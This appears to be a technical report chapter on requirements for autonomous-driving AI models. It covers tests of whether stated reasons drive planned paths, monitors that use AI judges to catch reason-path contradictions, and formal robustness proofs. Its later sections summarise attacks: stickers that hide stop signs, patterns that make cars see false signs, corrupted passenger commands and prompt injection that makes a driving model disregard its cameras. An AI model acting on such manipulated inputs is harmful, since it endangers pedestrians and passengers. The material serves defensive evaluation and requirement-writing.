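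The researchers edited the reasons in five ways. A language model rewrote the decision, for example changing a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right. A fixed template negated it, so stopping for a pedestrian became driving on because the road was clear. A third edit inserted a decision from another scene. The last two removed the content, one by deleting the text and the other by replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length.

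A model might react to any change in wording, so the team also tried a harmless paraphrase of each reason and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = (distance the edit moves the path) − (distance the paraphrase moves the path)

If a reversed reason moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 (invented figures), the effect is 0.6 metres. For scale, the team also measured how far each model's path moved when they blanked the cameras. They used 799 scenes from a dataset called DriveLM and 349 recorded driving events from another, PhysicalAI-AV, and ran everything with three random seeds. These are the average effects in metres over the whole path:

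| Model and dataset | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Reason deleted | Filler text | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 3.24 |
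| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than reversing its meaning did. For ORION, a rewritten decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning, but deleting its reason moved its path hardly any further than a paraphrase did. The images therefore seem to be enough for Alpamayo-1.5 to produce roughly the same path without a stated reason, although a contrary reason can still change the path.

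Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasons are "weakly coupled" to the driving. Even for Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision moved the path by 0.64 metres on average and its end point by 2.1 metres, whereas blanking the cameras moved the end point by 9.3 metres.

Whether 2.1 metres is small depends on the manoeuvre. A car that keeps a speed of 10 metres per second covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, while one that brakes from that speed at 2 metres per second squared stops after 25 metres. If every edit had switched the plan from one to the other, the end points would have moved by 39 metres. An average of 2.1 metres could mean that about one plan in 19 switched and the others did not change at all. It could also mean that every plan followed its edit and switched from a one-metre nudge to the left to a one-metre nudge to the right. A test criterion should therefore count how many plans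 switch to the new manoeuvre, because an average distance cannot distinguish these cases.

One objection to such tests is that the path may rightly stay the same if the original and edited reasons both justify it. For example, the car should brake whether the stated reason is a pedestrian or a red light. The team largely avoided this problem by changing the decision as well as the cause, and used a second language model to check that the rewritten and negated reasons called for a different manoeuvre. As a result, these edits can show whether the path depends on "slow down", but not whether it depends on "for the pedestrian".

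Another objection is that the edited text may be an unusual input. Training data presumably contains few examples in which a pedestrian stands in the road and the text describes the road as clear, so the model's reaction may be weak evidence of how it normally uses text. The paraphrase controls for new wording but not for this contradiction. Engineers could reduce the problem by having the model generate several reasons for the same images and swapping any two that call for different manoeuvres. The model would then have produced both texts itself for that scene.

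### When the car follows a wrong reason

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to each plan can add up in a driving simulator. On an empty street, they gave Alpamayo-1.5 a reason to brake for a car that was not there. This shortened each plan by only 0.39 metres over its first two seconds. But the model kept planning with the false reason, and after 5.9 seconds the simulated car was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. Manalu and colleagues edited single plans, so the distances they measured may understate the effect of a persistently wrong reason on the road.

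The simulator may have exaggerated the effect. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real roads, and a model that handles artificial images poorly may rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their distances as upper limits. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no effect when they gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons, but they tested only one scene. The two results are compatible if the text affects the driving in some scenes but not others.

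The simulator experiments on ORION agree with the tests on recorded scenes. Nguyen and colleagues took a reason that had made ORION brake and inserted it throughout another drive. The reason shortened the plan at 82 per cent of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. After they shuffled its words into nonsense, it still shortened the plan at 81 per cent of steps, by 0.43 metres. Repeating the word "depicts" had almost twice the effect. The text clearly influences ORION's path, but its meaning does not seem to matter.

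ORION's reasons nevertheless agreed with its driving more often than Alpamayo's did. When ORION's text called for slowing down, the car usually slowed down, probably because the same images influenced both the text and the driving. Such agreement is therefore not evidence that the car's path depends on the stated reason.

A car that depends on its stated reasons can also be dangerous when a reason is false. Nguyen and colleagues put a pedestrian near the kerb and gave Alpamayo-1.5 the false reason that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped when it used its own reasons. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it hit them in three of four trials. With a stopped car in the lane, the false reason had no effect.

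A model whose path follows its stated reason will also follow a mistaken reason. This can't happen in a model whose path does not depend on its reason, but the reason then doesn't explain the driving. Engineers who require the path to depend on the text should also require a separate safety check that does not use the text.

### Removing what the model mentions

To test whether a model's reasons depend on what the cameras show, Manalu and colleagues edited the object mentioned in the reason out of the images, then had the model generate a new reason and path. They tested AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models. If a reason mentioned a stopped truck, for example, software located the truck, traced its outline through every relevant frame and camera, and filled the gap with plausible background. People checked and corrected the outlines.

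A poorly erased truck may leave a shadow or the red glow of its tail lights, and the model could still react to these. The team had five people rate three removal methods and chose ObjectClear, which scored 4.61 out of 5 and also erases shadows and reflections. The team discarded scenes where traces remained, which left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

The new reasons no longer included the removed objects. This is good evidence that the sentences depend on the images, at least for objects that software can erase. But the new paths did not always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason for nudging right was a truck on the left. With the truck removed, the model generated a reason for nudging left, a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same. The team judged these cases by inspection and did not report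 how many there were or how far the paths moved.

Here it is harder to rule out that both reasons justify the same path. A car that stops for a pedestrian at a red light should still stop after someone erases the pedestrian from the scene, so the test is more informative where nothing else calls for the same manoeuvre. It also needs a control similar to the paraphrase, such as erasing an irrelevant parked car. If that changes the reason just as often, the model may be reacting to the editing.

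### Checking reason against path during driving

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited reasons with unedited paths. For each reason that called for moving left or right, they checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance.

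The Alpamayo results may partly reflect how the team measured direction. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason was to nudge left around a bin. The road curved to the right, so the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, and a check of the end point would count this as a contradiction. Relative to the centre of its lane, however, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as the reason stated. Alpamayo's small nudges are easy to confuse with bends in the road, so a fair comparison has to measure sideways movement relative to the lane.

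Yu and colleagues built a runtime monitor that compares each reason a driving model states with the path it plans. They collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo-1.5 in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives, and labelled them by hand. A third of the reasons were unreliable, mostly because they misdescribed the scene, for instance by placing a vehicle from the next lane directly ahead. Reasons for keeping to a lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for changing lane were reliable in only 16 of 42.

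They tested the monitor on the 100 reliable reasons, 26 of which the path contradicted. It gives a second AI model, the judge, the reason, the planned positions and speeds, and the path's distance from the lane centre. The judge rates their consistency from 1 to 5, and the monitor raises an alarm at 1 or 2. They compared four judges with a simpler monitor that matches phrases to movements by fixed rules:

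| Judge | Contradictions caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed rules) | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |

The lane information made a large difference. Without it, Claude Opus 5.5 caught 18 contradictions and raised 15 false alarms. Speed is still a problem, because Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second. Of the four judges, only Jev comes close to that rate, and it raises a false alarm on 30 per cent of consistent pairs. If ordinary driving resembled the test set and the judge could check every plan, even Claude Opus 5.5's false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would mean one false alarm every two seconds on average, which is far too often for the alarms to trigger emergency braking.

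With Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58 to 88 per cent, but lowered the share of contradictions caught from 88 to 60 per cent.

Contradictions seem to be a warning sign. Seven of the 26 contradictory paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 consistent ones. The monitor flagged all seven, whichever judge it used. It is not designed to catch the other two, because a dangerous path can match its stated reason. In a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, it flagged between seven and ten, depending on the judge.

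Yu and colleagues removed the unreliable reasons by hand before running the monitor, which nobody would do in a car. Without that step, the monitor would raise no alarm when a path matches a false description of the scene, and it might raise one when a path sensibly departs from that description. The researchers also ran the monitor on recorded plans, so they could not measure whether acting on its alarms makes driving safer.

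### Useful reasons and faithful reasons

Generating a reason may improve a model's driving even if the reason does not explain what the model does. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 scenes with and without its reasons, and found that the average path error was 11.8 per cent lower with them. They suppressed the reasons by limiting the model to one token of text. They acknowledge that they did not test meaningless text as long as the reasons, so the extra computation may have helped more than the content did.

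The researchers also added noise, fog and brightness changes to the images. When the reason changed, the path moved 5.3 times as far as when the reason stayed the same. A changed reason may therefore be a useful warning that the path has become unreliable. But bad images can disturb both the reason and the path, so this result is not evidence that the reason controls the path.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithful reasoning from "functional" reasoning, which improves driving whether or not it is faithful. They examined 200 samples from two versions of Alpamayo, one before and one after training with rewards. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasons differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Training with rewards often improved the path even when the reason was no better, and sometimes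 when the earlier version's reason fitted the scene better.

They then trained a model of their own to give more consistent reasons. It outputs a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre before the path. A second network, called Pinocchio, checks five links:

- whether the description fits the image
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the manoeuvre follows from the justification
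- whether the path carries out the manoeuvre
- whether the path fits the justification

Pinocchio learned from labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These labels agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the link. During training, the driving model received rewards for accurate paths and for passing Pinocchio's checks.

On about 20,000 German scenes, 61.4 per cent of the trained model's outputs passed all five checks. The figure was 43.4 per cent for a version rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5 per cent for one also rewarded for giving reasons like those in the expert examples. The paper's abstract reports the trained model's leads over these versions as gains of 18 and 4 per cent, but they are percentage points. The trained model's average path error was 4.32 metres, compared with 4.17 for the version trained only on paths.

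The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain because Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged the final results, so the model may partly have learned what Gemini accepts. The checks measure agreement, which ORION achieves without using the meaning of its text. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass all five checks and still compute its path some other way.

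They also inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model's reason and path were both appropriate, and matched each other, in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes instead of three, which the paper describes as a 1.6-fold improvement. All the models failed in more than 90 per cent of scenes, though none had been trained on AI-generated images.

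### A requirement for stated reasons

These methods could support a requirement on a driving model for the taxi: "When the model gives a reason for slowing down or moving sideways, the path shall depend on the manoeuvre in the reason, and the reason shall depend on the object it mentions." The test criterion could have five parts, with thresholds that are only examples:

| Test | Criterion |
|---|---|
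| Leave the reason and the images unedited | The path carries out the stated manoeuvre in at least 95% of scenes |
| Replace the reason with one for a different manoeuvre | The path switches to the new manoeuvre in at least 90% of scenes |
| Paraphrase the reason | The path keeps the original manoeuvre in at least 99% of scenes |
| Erase the object that the reason mentions | The new reason omits the object, and the path carries out the new manoeuvre, in at least 95% of scenes |
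| Erase an irrelevant object of similar size | The decision and the manoeuvre stay the same in at least 95% of scenes |

The engineers must define each manoeuvre in numbers. Slowing down could mean planning to cut speed by at least 20 per cent within three seconds, and moving left could mean planning to shift at least half a metre relative to the lane centre. They should replace reasons only in scenes where both manoeuvres are safe, such as a clear road with nobody behind, so that a model does not fail the test for avoiding a collision. They should erase objects only where nothing else justifies the same manoeuvre. Each test needs several hundred separate scenes. With 300, a result near 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points.

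Alpamayo-1.5 would probably fail the test on unedited reasons, because its path matched only 74 of 100 reasons even after Yu and colleagues had excluded the unreliable ones.

A model that passed the test would still need the separate safety check, because its path would follow its stated reasons even when they were mistaken. The test also covers only causes that software can erase, which excludes a wet road or a sharp bend. Manalu and colleagues found that most samples in DriveLM had no single removable object that a model would give as its reason. Passing also does not show that a stated reason is complete, since a car may slow down partly for a parked van that the reason leaves out.

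The requirement also does not protect people the model fails to notice. If the model misses the wheelchair user on the crossing, it may generate "keep speed because the road is clear" and drive on. The path would match the stated reason, and there would be no mentioned object to erase.

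## Requirements against deliberately manipulated inputs

A driving model may miss a wheelchair user by accident or because an attacker manipulated its input. A requirement against such attacks has to state which manipulations the network must withstand, how large they may be and how to measure their size. The German auditors' figure of 21 per cent accuracy under attack is hard to interpret because they gave a limit on the size of the manipulations without saying how they measured size.

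### A change no larger than ε

The formal definition treats an image as a list of brightness values and limits how far an attacker may move them. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe the permitted images around an original image x as

B(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}

where x′ is an altered image, the double bars measure the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. An adversarial input is an x′ in this set for which the network gives a wrong output. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong output, such as "80 km/h" for a stop sign. In an untargeted attack, any wrong output will do.

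Researchers mostly measure the size of a change in one of two ways, and the auditors' budget could refer to either. With the maximum norm (ℓ∞), the limit applies to each brightness value separately, so an ε of 2/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 2 on the 0–255 scale. With the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little.

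A requirement for a sign classifier could read: "For every image x in the test set and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 2/255, the network shall identify the sign correctly." *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) uses a weaker requirement, local robustness, which only requires the same answer for x and x′. A network that consistently misclassifies a sign would meet it, so a carmaker should require the correct answer.

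No useful network could meet the requirement for every possible image. Suppose a program gradually blends a picture of a 30 sign into a picture of an 80 sign. The network's answer has to change somewhere along the way, and the images just before and after that point differ by less than ε. Engineers therefore check the requirement around particular images and report the share of those images for which it holds.

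### What ε leaves out

A small ε covers only changes that people can hardly see, but an attacker at the roadside can make obvious ones. A black sticker on a white part of a sign can change brightness values by 200 levels, a hundred times the limit in the example. Raising ε to 200 levels would bring the sticker into the permitted set. But because every brightness value lies within 128 levels of mid-grey, the set would then also include a plain grey square, from which no network could identify the sign.

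The Euclidean norm has a similar problem. A sticker that covers 5 per cent of the image and changes each value there by 200 levels has the same norm as a change of about 45 levels to every value in the image. A requirement with an ε large enough to cover the sticker would also cover many strong disturbances that no sticker could produce.

Changes in light and viewing angle can also exceed a small ε without any attacker. Driving out of the shade may brighten a whole sign by 30 levels. If camera movement shifts the sign by one pixel, values along the edge of a digit can switch from black to white. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) explains that physical attacks often need larger changes than digital ones, partly because their patterns have to keep working as light and angle vary. However, a small ε allows an attacker to adjust each pixel separately, which usually requires access to the image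 data inside the car.

Engineers could instead describe the manipulation physically, for example as any sticker covering up to 5 per cent of a sign, seen from 10 to 50 metres away. This is closer to the threat, but harder to turn into a set of images that a program can check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest for programs that try to prove requirements on networks. One of the tasks comes closer to a physical description. In it, one network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the contestants have to prove that a classifier reads all of them correctly. Such a proof covers more realistic changes, but only those the generating network can produce.

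### Attack tests and proofs

To test a network with known attacks, engineers run each attack on each test image. If an attack finds an altered image that the network misreads, that image shows that the network fails the requirement. If the attacks find no such image, the network may still fail on one of the countless permitted images that the engineers did not test.

Engineers also cannot apply the 3/p rule for trials without a failure, because it assumes random samples and an attacker does not choose changes at random. The contest demonstrates this problem using networks whose designers deliberately hid wrong answers where they are hard to find with standard attacks. If testing finds no failures, the network may be robust or the attacks may have been weak.

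Suppliers could also train their networks against a published list of attacks, much as they could train on the simulated rain used in an audit. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, announces its test procedures beforehand, so manufacturers can plan for the results during development.

A mathematical proof covers all the permitted images at once. Instead of trying images, a program calculates limits on what the network can output for any of them. Take an invented network that receives only two brightness values, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and let ε be 0.1 in the maximum norm. The network first calculates a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₁ + x₂, and then the score

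m = b − 2a − 0.05

It outputs "stop sign" if m is positive. For the original image, m is 1 − 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.55. An attacker may choose any x₁ from 0.5 to 0.7 and any x₂ from 0.3 to 0.5, so a lies between 0 and 0.4, and b between 0.8 and 1.2. Combining the smallest b with the largest a gives m = 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.05 = −0.05. This is negative, so the program has not yet proved anything.

However, no single image produces that result, because the smallest b needs x₁ = 0.5 and the largest a needs x₁ = 0.7. The program can split the permitted images at x₁ = 0.6 and repeat the calculation for each half:

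| Range of x₁ | Largest a | Smallest b | Lowest possible m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Both limits are positive, so the network classifies every permitted image as a stop sign. The best programs calculate tighter limits and choose better splits. But a large network may need so many splits that the program runs out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample.

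Another approach is to design networks whose robustness is easier to prove. If changing the input by a Euclidean distance d can change a score by at most K × d, then a score of m stays positive for every change smaller than m/K. With m = 0.5 and K = 1, the score stays positive for every change smaller than 0.5. For ordinary networks, engineers can calculate a value for K by multiplying the limits of all the layers, but the product is often so large that the proved distance is tiny. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) restricts every layer of its network so that K stays at 1.

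Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. A program adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and takes the most common answer. Yan and Yin give the distance within which this answer cannot change:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, R is about 0.64. The program has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. It also has to run the network many times for each image, which is a drawback in a car that processes ten images a second.

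### How far proofs reach

Researchers measure progress by certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a network is correct and a program has proved that it stays correct for every permitted change. These are recent results on standard collections of photographs:

| Images | Permitted change | Correct on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object, 32 by 32 pixels) | 2/255, maximum norm | 83.5% | 66.0% |
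| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, maximum norm | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds) | 1/255, maximum norm | 41.2% | 27.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds) | 36/255, Euclidean norm | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1, Euclidean norm | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The first three rows come from Ladner and colleagues. The ImageNet rows are for versions of LipNeXt with two billion weights, so proofs are now possible for large networks. But ε values in the two norms are not comparable, and a Euclidean ε of 1 allows only small changes. An attacker could switch one colour value of one pixel from zero to full brightness, or change every value in an image of 224 by 224 pixels by about two-thirds of a brightness level.

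Training a network to withstand larger changes lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. The network trained for changes of 8/255 misclassifies 43 per cent of them. Requiring that level of robustness could make a car less safe, because it encounters unaltered scenes all the time and is rarely, if ever, attacked.

Computing time is another limit. For a wider CIFAR-10 network, a leading program left 1,433 of 10,000 images unsettled after 1,000 seconds on each, or more than 16 days of computing on those images. This network's accuracy was 85.4 per cent, higher than that of the network in the first row, but its certified accuracy was lower, at 60.3 per cent. Some of the unsettled images may be safe, so certified accuracy depends on the program as well as the network.

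Proofs are easier for traffic sign classifiers than for systems that interpret street scenes, because a sign classifier receives a small picture of a single sign. Postovan and Erașcu contributed three sign classifiers to the contest, for pictures between 30 and 64 pixels wide. The best of them correctly identifies 96.5 per cent of German signs in unaltered pictures. In 2022, no program in the contest could handle these networks. In 2023, the most successful program answered 39 of 45 questions about them, though the organisers penalised three of its answers.

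Detectors are much harder to verify formally. To include one in the contest, researchers replaced most of the detector YOLOv2 with a far smaller network and reduced the images to 52 by 52 pixels. A one-megapixel camera image has about 370 times as many pixels, and a pedestrian 30 pixels tall would fill more than half the height of the reduced image. Even with these simplifications, the requirement is only that at least one box still identifies the object. *LipSSD* (2026) concludes that formal verification is not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets.

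The contest's camera-movement tasks cover equally small changes, such as a shift of 0.01 mm or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 0.01 mm in less than a millionth of a second.

Progress is quick within these limits. In July 2026, the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the contest, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its two developers had built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108. But researchers often simplify networks to suit the programs, so these figures do not show how well the programs would work on a carmaker's network.

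An assessor also has to trust the program. The winner gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the program in fourth place gave 94. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that others can check. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) acknowledges that its proof assumes exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds its numbers, so an answer very close to the boundary could differ between the proof and the car.

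A carmaker could reasonably require proofs of robustness for a small sign classifier and a small ε. For the taxi's pedestrian detector, it still has to rely on attack tests, which can only show that the tested attacks failed.

### Stickers on stop signs

Most attack tests use research networks, but a car has other software around its network. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested attacks on four production car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, so there were five functions to attack.

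The researchers tried three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a car. They had no access to the cars' software, so they prepared each attack on two publicly available networks and hoped it would also work on the cars. Three attacks, two networks and five functions make 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, in an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

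The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Of the 30 combinations, two hid the sign in all three runs and the other 28 had no effect, a success rate of 6.67 per cent. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent when an attack prepared on one network was tried on another. Both successful combinations were against the same car's stop sign function, which therefore failed in every run against two of the six attack set-ups. That car's speed limit function withstood all six.

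With only three runs, a sticker that works in 63 per cent of runs has a 5 per cent chance of failing every time, so some of the 28 combinations might have worked with more attempts. Wang and colleagues reply that each run gives the car several opportunities to detect the sign. They also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate counts all sales of five brands, but for four of them they tested only one model.

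### Cars that remember signs

To find out why the attacks did so badly, the researchers parked each car in front of an unaltered sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds, and hid it for up to a minute. They then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory every time. These cars store a sign's type and position until they pass it. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps an object in memory for no more than three seconds.

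| Car | Sign | Attack set-ups that hid it, of 6 | Remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop | 0 | No |
| Car 2 | Stop | 2 | Yes |
| Car 2 | 25 mph | 0 | Yes |
| Car 3 | 25 mph | 0 | Yes |
| Car 4 | 25 mph | 0 | Yes |

If a car remembers signs, an attacker who wants to hide one has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attacker who wants the car to see a false sign has to succeed only once. If the attack succeeds at moment i with probability fᵢ, there are n moments and they are independent, then

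- a hidden sign stays hidden with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ
- a false sign appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

Suppose there are 20 such moments and the attack succeeds at each with a probability of 90 per cent. The sign stays hidden throughout in 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, of approaches. With the same success rate, a false sign is almost certain to appear, since the chance of failing 20 times is 0.1²⁰. Wang and colleagues consider two to five moments more realistic, because a car may need up to a second to memorise a sign:

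| Moments | Real sign stays hidden, 90% success at each | Real sign stays hidden, 50% | False sign appears, 50% | False sign appears, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 25% | 75% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 3% | 97% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 0.0001% | over 99.99% | 88% |

In practice, the 20 moments are not independent, just as successive images of a dark coat are not. If an attack worked at either all 20 moments or none, its success rate for the whole approach would still be 90 per cent. The two successful attacks hid the stop sign in all six runs even though that car has a memory, so they probably worked at nearly every moment.

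An attack's success also varies with distance, and the distance at which it works worst matters most. In tests on the network it was designed for, one attack hid the sign in 100 per cent of images at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10 per cent at 5 to 10 metres. It averaged 57 per cent, but Wang and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for memory, it would succeed 7 per cent of the time over the whole approach to the sign. For attacks transferred to six other public networks, allowing for memory reduced the average from 39 to 13 per cent.

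These estimates suggest that memory explains much of the gap between attack success in the papers and on the cars. But Car 1 withstood every attack without such a memory, and the only car that failed has one. Something else must have protected Car 1, perhaps a network that differs more from the public ones. Wang and colleagues therefore call memory "one potential major factor".

### Requirements on the network or on the car

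Suppose an attack leaves a network able to detect a stop sign at only one moment in ten. The network would fail almost any requirement placed on it, but a car that remembers detected signs and has 20 independent chances would still recognise the sign in 88 per cent of approaches. The same car would also accept a false sign in 88 per cent of approaches if its network reported one at only one moment in ten, even though that error rate looks much better than missing a real sign nine times in ten.

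Engineers might respond by requiring five detections before the car accepts a sign. With 20 independent moments, the car would then accept the false sign in only 4 per cent of approaches, but it would also recognise the attacked stop sign in only 4 per cent. The rule changes both results without changing either network, so a requirement on the network alone cannot determine how well the car resists either attack.

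A carmaker should set requirements for the whole car, with separate ones for hidden signs and false signs. A requirement for hidden signs could read, "With any sticker from the agreed test set, the car shall recognise a stop sign before reaching it in at least 99 per cent of approaches." Engineers can then work back to limits for the network at each distance, using the car's memory rule and a measured estimate of how far the network's results at different moments depend on each other. They have to recalculate these limits if the memory rule changes.

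Engineers still need to test the network itself, partly because tests on cars are slow. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car for 42 runs. At that pace, the 300 successful runs needed to show a failure rate below 1 per cent would take over 14 hours for one sticker and one sign, and the lighting would change during the test. They could use thousands of images to find the most dangerous stickers and distances, then try those on the car.

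### Why attackers have no failure rate

The 6.67 per cent is an average over combinations that the researchers chose, most of which a competent attacker would discard, so it is not the probability that an attack on a car will succeed. An attacker could rent the vulnerable car, try all six set-ups in a car park and use one that works. The success rate against that car's stop sign function would then be close to 100 per cent.

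Failure rates suit causes that occur regardless of the car's weaknesses. Low sun, for example, occurs on a certain share of journeys whether or not a camera copes with it, so analysts can estimate how often it will cause trouble. Attacks are harder to estimate because an attacker looks for the conditions in which a car fails and repeats them. There may also be no attacks for years, and then they may become common within a week because somebody has published a method.

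Failures under attack are also linked across a fleet. Brake parts generally wear out at different times in different cars, but one sticker at a busy junction could cause errors in every passing car with the same software.

Cybersecurity engineers rate how feasible an attack is instead of estimating how often it will happen. In ISO/SAE 21434, the standard Pavlitska and colleagues used for their threat analysis, the rating runs from very low to high. One method in the standard bases the rating on five factors: how long the attack takes to prepare, how much expertise it needs, how much the attacker must know about the target, how easily the attacker can reach the target, and what equipment the attack needs.

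For stickers on a stop sign, most of these factors favour the attacker. Wang and colleagues did not need to know how the cars' software worked, and anyone can walk up to a road sign. Expertise is more of an obstacle, since the team had to reconstruct all three attacks from papers with no released code. But once somebody publishes a pattern that works, the next attacker needs much less expertise.

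The feasibility of an attack can rise after a car goes on sale. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested patterns that cars mistake for traffic signs but that look like advertisements or graffiti to people. The patterns succeeded in an average of 83.3 per cent of physical tests across different distances, angles and lighting. Against the sign recognition systems of two leading car brands, they succeeded in 97 per cent of tests. In a simulation of the whole driving system, they always caused an unnecessary emergency stop.

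These results are consistent with the low rate that Wang and colleagues found, because making a car see a false sign is easier than hiding a real one if the car remembers what it sees. But an analyst who had rated all sign attacks as barely feasible from the earlier tests would have had to revise the rating within about a year. Carmakers have to keep such ratings up to date while their cars are on the road, as is also expected under United Nations cybersecurity rules.

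A requirement can reflect this by describing the attacker instead of a rate. For example, it might state that a team with public tools, one month and its own car, but no access to the car's software, must not be able to hide a stop sign from the car in more than one approach in 100. Testers with the same resources would then attempt the attack. If they failed, the test would show that those resources were not enough for that team, though another team might still succeed.

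### Misleading text

Driving models that process language can also receive instructions as text, such as a transcript of a passenger's spoken command. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested how two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models respond when such commands contain errors that don't change their meaning. They left the camera images unaltered.

In 195 recorded scenes, the researchers tried several corrupted versions of each command. As with false signs, an attack counted as successful if any version worked. By this count, the attacks changed the content of the model's stated reason in up to 89 per cent of scenes.

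In 50 simulated drives, each planning step received only one randomly corrupted command. The attacks still succeeded against the car's path in up to 72 per cent of drives and against the stated reason in up to 62 per cent. An attack counted as successful if the path or reason got worse by more than a set amount for several steps in a row. This did not require a crash, although collisions and departures from the road also increased. Changes in the reason and changes in the path were only weakly related, which agrees with what Manalu and colleagues found when they edited the reasons directly. Simple rules that filter the incoming text reduced the problem substantially.

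An attacker might also insert new instructions, an attack called prompt injection. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports that even a short inserted phrase can make a driving model disregard what its cameras show. Conti, Perinello and Salviati (2026), in *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility*, describe indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in outside material that the model reads, such as a web page. They reviewed 35 studies of language models in transport, mostly for managing and predicting traffic, and found that only one included even a partial assessment of vulnerabilities.

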